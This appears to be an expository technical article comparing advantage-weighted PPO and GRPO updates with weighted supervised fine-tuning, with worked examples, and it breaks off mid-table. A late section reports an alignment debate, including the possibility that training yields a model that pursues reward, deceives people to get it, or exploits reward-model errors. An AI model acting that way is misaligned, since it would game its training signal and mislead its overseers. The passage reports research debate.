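# Advantage-weighted updates in PPO and RLHF compared with weighted supervised fine-tuning

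## Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a second model trained on human judgements scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score to make that answer more or less likely. The algorithm most closely associated with RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler. It trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers. Developers usually run SFT before reinforcement learning.

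SFT and PPO both adjust the log-probability of an answer. SFT gives every answer the same weight, while PPO multiplies each update by the advantage, which is positive for answers that scored better than expected and negative for answers that scored worse. Whether SFT with well-chosen weights could replace PPO, without the scoring model or the sampling, depends on details of the two losses.

### The language model as a policy, and the SFT loss

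A language model takes in the text so far and puts out one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $v$ is a candidate for the next token. Reinforcement learning has its own words for these things, which Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, maps onto language models. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy. So the language model simply is the policy. An answer $y$ that the model samples for a prompt $x$, one token at a time, is a rollout, and its log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

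$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT trains on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ that was written by a person or another model and is treated as correct. The loss for one demonstration is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and the loss for a dataset is the average over demonstrations, so each has weight 1. Patel points out that this is the pre-training loss applied to a smaller and better dataset. The one common change is to sum the loss over only the answer's tokens, so that the model does not also learn to write prompts.

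The gradient of this loss is easiest to see at the logits. The log-probability of the target token is $z_{y_t} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u)$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t) & \text{if } v = y_t \\ -\pi(v \mid s_t) & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the next token in the demonstration is "yes". A gradient step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.8 and lowers those of "no" and "maybe" by 0.7 and 0.1, all times the learning rate, so the changes sum to zero. The most probable wrong token gets the largest decrease. The increase for the target token is largest when its probability is low and approaches zero as its probability nears 1. SFT therefore updates tokens by different amounts even when every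 weight equals 1.

### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave RLHF for language models its standard form. The OpenAI team started from the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

The first stage is SFT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over a set of about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, but Ouyang and colleagues continued training because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. Even before reinforcement learning, then, the model that best fit the held-out demonstrations was not the one people rated highest.

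In the second stage people compare answers instead of writing them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from the models. These rankings train the reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The training rests on an assumption known in statistics as the Bradley-Terry model: the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss on one comparison is

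$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so a raw score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

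The scores are also noisy. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on four groups of labelers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

The third stage needs prompts but no human labels, and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. The policy, starting from the SFT model, writes answers, and PPO adjusts it to maximize

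$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, here the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. On average it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. (The objective has a closed-form optimum, on which the view of RLHF as reward-weighted supervised learning rests.)

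The penalty is there because the reward model's scores can be wrong. Patel gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which the reward model was trained only on pairs of coherent, high-quality answers, where the better answer differed from the worse one in formatting. The reward model may then give a high score to well-formatted nonsense, and without the penalty the policy will learn to produce it. Staying near the reference keeps the policy among answers for which the scores are still meaningful.

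Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. They also preferred the models trained with PPO to those that had only SFT. This last result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears, because the PPO models benefited from tens of thousands of rankings that the SFT models never used. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of a different loss with those of more and different data.

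### The policy gradient and the baseline

How does one raise an expected score when the score comes from outside and the tokens in between are random draws? No derivative passes through the act of sampling. The policy gradient gets around this. Write $R(x, y)$ for everything inside the brackets above, score and penalty together. For one prompt the expected value is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x, y)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

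$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this produces averages to zero, for the reason given below.) We can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging, without differentiating the score.

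SFT moves the model in the direction $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when $y$ is the demonstration. For a single rollout, the policy gradient is therefore an SFT step multiplied by $R$. Patel introduces the policy gradient as the SFT loss with each sample's loss multiplied by its reward. The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

REINFORCE is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score to be expected for the prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the identity that makes this legitimate:

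$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline drops out of the average whatever its value.

Subtracting a baseline from the scores can reduce the noise in the updates without changing their average. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5 and its own logit, and they score 11 and 10. Without a baseline, a rollout of the better answer moves that answer's logit by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a rollout of the worse one moves the same logit by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, but each update is at least 20 times that size. With a baseline of 10.5, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5, so the two rollouts move the logit by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both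 updates now equal the original average, so no noise remains in this example.

The identity holds only if the answers come from the policy being trained and the baseline does not depend on the choice being evaluated, though it may depend on the prompt and earlier tokens. Lambert works through the case where the copy of the model that writes the answers differs slightly from the copy that learns from them. The baseline term then no longer averages to zero, and the remainder causes a steady drift in the model's parameters. The identity fails completely for demonstrations. Each has weight 1, so subtracting a baseline of 1 would reduce every update to zero.

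### Value network, advantage and generalized advantage estimation

One number per prompt is a crude baseline for an answer of several hundred tokens. A strong answer can contain a wrong turn, and a weak one can start well. PPO therefore uses a baseline for each partial answer. Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected final score from state $s_t$ onwards if the policy carries on as usual, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ the expected score once the next token is $y_t$. The advantage is the difference:

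$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse a token is than what the policy would do on average at that point. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note that weighting the policy gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

Computing $V$ exactly would require generating and scoring every possible continuation, so PPO trains a separate value network to estimate it. This network, usually about as large as the policy, takes the prompt and partial answer and predicts the score still to come. Training minimizes the squared error between its predictions and the scores the rollouts later receive. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value network from a copy of the reward model.

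An imperfect value network leaves a choice. One can trust its predictions after every token, which gives steady but possibly biased estimates, or wait for the real score at the end, which is unbiased but noisy. Generalized advantage estimation, from the same 2015 paper, mixes the two:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

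Each $\delta_t$ is the amount by which the forecast changed when token $t$ appeared, plus any reward $r_t$ that arrived with it. A token's advantage is its own $\delta_t$ plus the later ones, each weighted less the further away it is. $\gamma$ discounts distant rewards, and researchers working on language models nearly always set it to 1. $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights on later terms shrink, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default.

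Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a score of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty. The value network predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The temporal-difference errors, which are the changes from each prediction to the next and from the last prediction to the final score, are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0$ these are the advantages, and the second token counts as a mistake. With $\lambda = 1$ each advantage is the final score minus the prediction, so the second token gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and counts as a good choice. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it gets 0.28. Whether the policy should produce that token more often therefore depends on how much one trusts the value network. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias however inaccurate the network is, while a smaller $\lambda$ introduces bias only to the extent that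 the network is wrong.

### PPO's clipped loss

Writing rollouts is expensive, and it would be wasteful to use each batch for a single gradient step. After the first step, however, the current model is no longer the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that did the sampling. A token twice as likely now as it was then counts double. (The correction is approximate, since it leaves out the changed probability of the tokens before.) At the first step on a batch every ratio equals 1, and the gradient of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ is just the policy gradient.

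The ratio brings a problem of its own. If a token has a positive advantage, $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ keeps growing as the token becomes more probable, so repeated steps on one batch can carry the policy a very long way on the strength of a few samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a stop to that with this loss:

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[ \min\big( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \big) \Big]$$

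The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. The ratio corrects for the sample having been generated by an older version of the policy. Clipping keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. PPO then takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the limit applies only when it lowers the objective.

A token with probability 0.10 at sampling and advantage +1 has the ordinary gradient until its probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, and because it is constant, the gradient is zero. If updates on other tokens have instead lowered the probability to 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 and the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. With an advantage of −1, the downward push stops once the probability falls below 0.08 but continues if the probability has risen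 to 0.15. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours.

The full training loss also includes the value network's squared error and, in the original version, a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. In RLHF, the reward includes a KL penalty that restrains the policy relative to a fixed reference model, whereas clipping restrains it relative to the copy that generated the current batch. That copy changes with every batch.

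Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, the best of several KL penalties scored 0.74, and the loss with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. These were small networks learning from scratch, and the result applies only in part to language models. Lambert observes that developers often take just one gradient step per batch when training a language model. The ratio is then always 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO's policy update reduces to the plain advantage-weighted policy gradient. Tülu 3, an open model family, used four updates per batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters but one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

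### GRPO and current practice

The value network is the costliest part of PPO and in some ways the shakiest. It takes about as much memory as the policy, and it has to learn a forecast for every token although the reward model normally gives a score only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the group supplies the baseline:

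$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four score the same, the advantages are all zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so GRPO lacks the token-by-token credit that the value network was meant to provide. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The group mean technically breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer being scored, since each answer contributes to its own mean. This does little harm, because Lambert shows that, before dividing by the standard deviation, using the mean of the other answers instead only rescales the advantages by $G/(G-1)$.

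DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions and made one update after each round of sampling. Accuracy rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The questions came from the SFT data, so new problems cannot explain the gain, but the reward model added information that was not used in SFT.

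PPO and GRPO are the main frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models today, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). RLHF with learned preference scores developed around PPO. GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, where a verifier (a program that marks answers right or wrong) can replace the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a general shift towards such rewards and estimates that dropping the value network roughly halves memory and compute. But DeepSeek also used GRPO to fit its general-purpose model to human preferences, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Newer variants mostly change the ratio and the clipping. GSPO, for instance, computes one ratio per answer instead of one per token, which *Exploration of Reinforcement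 Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains as a way to reduce noise.

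## How the advantage sets the strength and direction of each update

PPO's loss contains a ratio of probabilities where the SFT loss has a logarithm, so at first sight the two have little in common. Differentiating the ratio brings the logarithm back:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \rho_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

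At the first gradient step on fresh rollouts every ratio is 1, so PPO moves the policy in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[ \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \big]$$

If every $\hat{A}_t$ were 1, this update would be SFT on the same rollouts. The first step of PPO is therefore weighted SFT on the model's own answers, with the advantages as weights, some of which are negative.

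Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) presented this derivation in *A2C is a special case of PPO* and checked it in code. A2C is an older algorithm whose loss is the advantage times the log-probability. They limited PPO to one update per batch, matched the remaining settings and trained both algorithms to balance a pole on a cart. After 3,000 steps, the two networks were identical.

In practice the ratio may differ slightly from 1. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, changes the probabilities from one pass to the next. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) disable it for this reason in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Large systems also use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute gradients. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*) found that two such programs, running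 a 30-billion-parameter model with identical parameters, assigned somewhat different probabilities to the same tokens. The ratio varied most for rare tokens.

### An example with four answers

Suppose the policy generates four different answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0. With the mean score of 1 as the baseline, the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1.

| Score | Weight in SFT | Raw score as weight | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
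|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 | +1.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

We can see what these weights do by treating each answer as a single choice with its own logit. In this example, the policy gives each of the four sampled answers probability 0.1 and spreads the other 0.6 over answers it did not sample. An update with the sum of the four weighted gradients changes the logit of answer $i$ by the learning rate times $w_i - \pi_i \sum_j w_j$.

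With SFT weights, all four sampled answers rise by 0.6 and the unsampled ones fall by 2.4 in total. The policy learns to repeat itself, bad answers included. With raw scores, the changes are +2.6, +0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, and the unsampled answers again lose 2.4, although nobody has scored them. The advantages sum to zero, so the second term disappears and each logit changes by exactly its advantage. The unsampled answers stay where they were. (In a real model all answers share parameters, so an update to one also moves others.)

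The second answer has a positive score, but its advantage is zero because the policy's average score is also 1, so the update leaves its logit unchanged. Suppose the four answers are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. Adding a quarter of each advantage to the corresponding logit raises the expected score from 1 to 1.41, which lowers the second answer's advantage to −0.41. The next update therefore lowers that answer's logit. In SFT, a demonstration's weight does not change as the policy improves.

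### What clipping changes over later steps

Once the policy has moved, the weight on a token is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ until clipping sets it to zero. With a limit of 0.2, the stopping points are:

| Probability at sampling | Upward push stops at | Downward push stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | no limit (1.08) | 0.72 |

The size of the advantage does not affect these numbers. A token with advantage +2 reaches its limit sooner than one with +0.2, but both stop at the same ratio. With one gradient step per batch, the size of the advantage determines the size of the update. With many steps on the same batch, the sign of the advantage matters more relative to its size.

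The limit is also less strict than the table suggests, because clipping does not move a ratio back once it has passed the limit. A single step can take the ratio from 1.19 to 1.4, and updates for other tokens can move it further.

Because the limit is a ratio, rare tokens can gain very little probability per batch. A token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002, while a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and that the policy's answers were becoming nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2 kept the answers more varied. When this change was added, as one of several made in turn, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38 points. The new limit still restricts rare tokens. *UP* (2026)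 calculates that a token at 0.01 now stops at 0.0128. According to *BandPO* (2026), letting a token at 0.08 rise by 0.4 would require a limit of about 5.

Qi and colleagues point to the opposite problem with high-probability tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside the limit, although the probability has moved by 19 percentage points. If it rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, but the probability has moved by less than 1 percentage point. Their alternative stops updates based on how much the whole distribution has changed, and it outperformed GRPO on AIME 2024.

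Clipping makes PPO differ most from SFT on the tokens that SFT pushes hardest, which are the unlikely ones. If a token in a demonstration has probability 0.01, SFT gives its logit 99% of the maximum push, and nearly as much on each later pass through the data until the token becomes likely. PPO stops raising such a token's probability after an increase of 0.002, and continues only if the policy samples the token again in a later batch and its advantage is again positive.

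### Normalization and the learning rate

For a plain gradient step, multiplying every advantage by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10, so the scale of the reward matters. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, and the standard deviations of their scores were 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. Without normalization, swapping one model for another would have changed the step size by up to 40%. Like most implementations of PPO, theirs "whitens" the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

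Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number doesn't change their relative weights. It also has a limited effect on step size, because the usual optimizer, Adam, already scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels most of any constant factor. Subtracting the batch mean can affect an individual token more. If the value network has underestimated returns and the average advantage in a batch is +0.3, a token with advantage +0.1 ends up at −0.2, and PPO lowers that token's probability instead of raising it.

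GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's own group, which changes the relative weights of different prompts. Scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 3, 1, 0 and 0, although the differences are a tenth as large. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With a learned reward model, gaps that small are probably noise, and the division gives them the same influence as a clear difference in quality. Adam cannot undo this because it receives only the combined gradient of the batch.

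### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages depend only on the solve rate $p$, the fraction of the policy's answers that are right. With the mean reward as baseline, each right answer has advantage $1 - p$ and each wrong answer has advantage $-p$. A group of $G$ answers has $Gp$ right and $G(1-p)$ wrong, so the total positive and total negative weights both have size $Gp(1-p)$, or $p(1-p)$ per answer.

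Dividing by the standard deviation, which for 0/1 scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, changes both totals to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive both results. With eight answers per prompt, one, four or seven right answers give:

| Solve rate | Advantage of a right / wrong answer | Total each way, per answer | After division: right / wrong | Total each way, per answer |
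|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.109 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 1/2 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.25 | +1 / −1 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.109 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0.331 |

On a hard prompt, one right answer gets a large push up and seven wrong answers get small pushes down. On an easy prompt, one wrong answer gets a large push down and seven right answers get small pushes up. Prompts of medium difficulty have the most total weight, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards reduces the difference. A prompt with a solve rate of 1/2 has 2.3 times the weight of one at 1/8 without the division and 1.5 times with it. Compared with a prompt at 1%, it has 25 times the weight without the division and 5 times with it. In SFT, a demonstration has weight 1 however often the model already solves the prompt.

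*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses these two totals to compare about 25 weighting schemes. To separate changes that new methods often make together, it describes each scheme on three axes, which are difficulty (which solve rates get the most weight), sign (whether the positive and negative totals are equal) and scale (the overall size, which acts as a change of learning rate). The paper discusses one scheme that gives weight to a right answer only when it is the only correct one among eight. This scheme moves weight to hard prompts, drops all negative weight and shrinks the average update, so a comparison with GRPO cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

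### Which function of the solve rate each weighting maximizes

A change of weights can also change what training maximizes. Let $\nabla_S$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over right answers and $\nabla_F$ the average over wrong ones. The identity that justifies the baseline says that the average over all of the model's answers is zero, so

$$p \nabla_S + q \nabla_F = 0$$

Pushing right answers up and pushing wrong answers down are therefore, on average, the same movement. Now give right answers the weight $w_S$ and wrong answers the weight $-w_F$. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p \nabla_S$, the expected update is

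$$w_S\, p \nabla_S - w_F\, q \nabla_F = (w_S + w_F)\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

Only the gap between the two weights matters. If the gap depends on $p$, the update is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ whose derivative is that gap. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove a version of this for groups of any size. The results for large groups are below, and the totals for most of the schemes come from Decugis and colleagues.

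| Scheme | Weight if right / wrong | Positive total | Negative total | Function maximized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 / 0 | $p$ | 0 | $p$ |
| Constant baseline of ½ | ½ / −½ | $p/2$ | $q/2$ | $p$ |
| Mean baseline | $q$ / $-p$ | $pq$ | $pq$ | $p$ |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{q/p}$ / $-\sqrt{p/q}$ | $\sqrt{pq}$ | $\sqrt{pq}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
| MaxRL (divides by the mean) | $q/p$ / −1 | $q$ | $q$ | $\log p$ |
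| SFT on the model's right answers, equal total per prompt | $1/p$ / 0 | 1 | 0 | $\log p$ |
| Division by the variance | $1/p$ / $-1/q$ | 1 | 1 | $\log(p/q)$ |

(Decugis and colleagues list REINFORCE with totals of $p$ and $q$, which fits scores of +1 and −1. With scores of 1 and 0, wrong answers have no weight.)

The first three schemes have the same expected update although their positive and negative totals are quite different. What the split changes is the noise in a finite sample and, over repeated steps, which tokens hit the clipping limit. (Decugis and colleagues find that the split also affects the diversity of answers, which bears on whether training must push bad answers down.)

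The functions can rank the same improvements differently. Suppose a model can improve on only one of two prompts, raising $p$ from 10% to 20% on the first or from 50% to 65% on the second. Maximizing $p$ favours the second, which gains 0.15 against 0.10. The logarithm favours the first, by 0.69 to 0.26. GRPO's function narrowly favours the second, by 0.30 to 0.28. Dividing by the standard deviation began as a way to stabilize training, but it also mildly favours hard prompts.

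Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. All of them increase with $p$, so they rank policies the same way on a single prompt, and a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under each. Davis and Recht compare the choice to picking between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. Thrampoulidis and colleagues work backwards, choosing a function and deriving the weights from it. The correspondence between weights and functions holds for 0/1 rewards, fresh samples and no KL penalty, and is only approximate once clipping takes effect.

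### No gradient when all answers score alike

A group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no reward signal, and such groups are common. With a solve rate of 1/8, there is a 34% chance that all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, and with a solve rate of 1% the chance is 92%. Prompts that the policy learns to solve every time also stop providing a signal, so the useful part of each batch shrinks during training. *DAPO* keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts that each have both right and wrong answers. Adding this step after its other changes raised its AIME score from 42 to 50.

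A larger group makes a lucky success more likely, but the difficulty runs deeper than the sampling. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the exact expected gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6 L \gamma \cdot \text{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the answer's length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. When the policy's answers are nearly all equally bad, the gradient is close to zero however much room there is for improvement. They prove a similar result for PPO.

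They then looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and found many in three of the datasets. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a story, PPO changed a prompt's reward more when the initial spread of rewards was larger (a correlation of 0.48). For SFT, the correlation was 0.05. Higher learning rates and bonuses for randomness did not solve the problem. A short SFT phase before reinforcement learning worked much better. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all of them.

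The advantage can only rank answers the policy already produces, which limits PPO when the policy almost never produces a good one. SFT does not have this limit because its weight does not depend on how the model's own answers compare. A demonstration of a good answer still has weight 1, and its unlikely tokens get nearly the maximum push. This is a reason to run SFT before PPO, but it does not mean that SFT could replace PPO.

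### Reward as a multiplier and reward as a goal

In all of these formulas, the reward multiplies a gradient and is never an input to the policy. Some writers on AI alignment have drawn conclusions from this about what goals trained models will have.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is a schedule of reinforcement rather than a description of a goal, and that reinforcement learning does not generally produce a system that seeks reward. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button did not lead to the action, so the press does not strengthen them, and the AI acquires no motive to seize the button.

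Ringer (2022) makes the same point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* by comparing training to breeding dogs, rather than to teaching a dog that sits because it wants biscuits. The breeder keeps the dogs that sit and kills the others, so later dogs sit although no dog ever had a biscuit. As evidence, Ringer cites an experiment with the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had rewarded reaching the coin, but running right had earned the same reward.

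Turner and Ringer both limit the claim. Turner applies it to "model-free" policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the system does not plan with a learned model of its environment. Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument in ways the essay does not analyze. This leaves a large gap for RLHF, which always starts from a pretrained model. A model pretrained on text about reward models may have thoughts about reward from the first batch, and training can then strengthen them. Ringer accepts that training could still produce a model with a goal close to reward, and that such a model might deceive people to achieve it.

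The replies to Turner's essay mostly concern what training selects for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answers that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to favour the first policy. Steven Byrnes replies that a system which comes to value the task early on may avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if reward and task almost always agree, but much less plausible if they constantly differ in small ways, because then a system that reasons about the reward always does slightly better. Richard Ngo thinks Turner overstates both the point and the number of people who had missed it. Chris van Merwijk says the point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper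 he co-wrote.

The update rule supports the weaker half of Turner's argument, since nothing in it makes reward the model's goal. But multiplying log-probability gradients by the advantage is also, by construction, a way to increase expected reward, and the rule does not determine which kind of policy will achieve this. Finnveden's condition seems to hold in RLHF, where labelers disagree about a quarter of the time and the reward model is even less reliable. A policy could exploit those errors by reasoning about the reward or by learning habits that happen to score well. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and neither essay tests it on a language model.

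A recent experiment shows that the weights on the training answers determine little by themselves. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same randomly assigned rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, when the developers had begun adding higher-quality data. Over 16 pairs of runs on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. On the later checkpoint's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Each comparison used the same answers and rewards, so the difference came from the models.

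### Do advantage updates drive the policy to a single answer?

Turner and Einhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the advantage itself causes mode collapse, in which a policy ends up giving one answer almost every time. In their example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The value estimate starts at 0 and is replaced after each episode by the reward just received. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

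| Episode | Word | Value estimate | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.88 |

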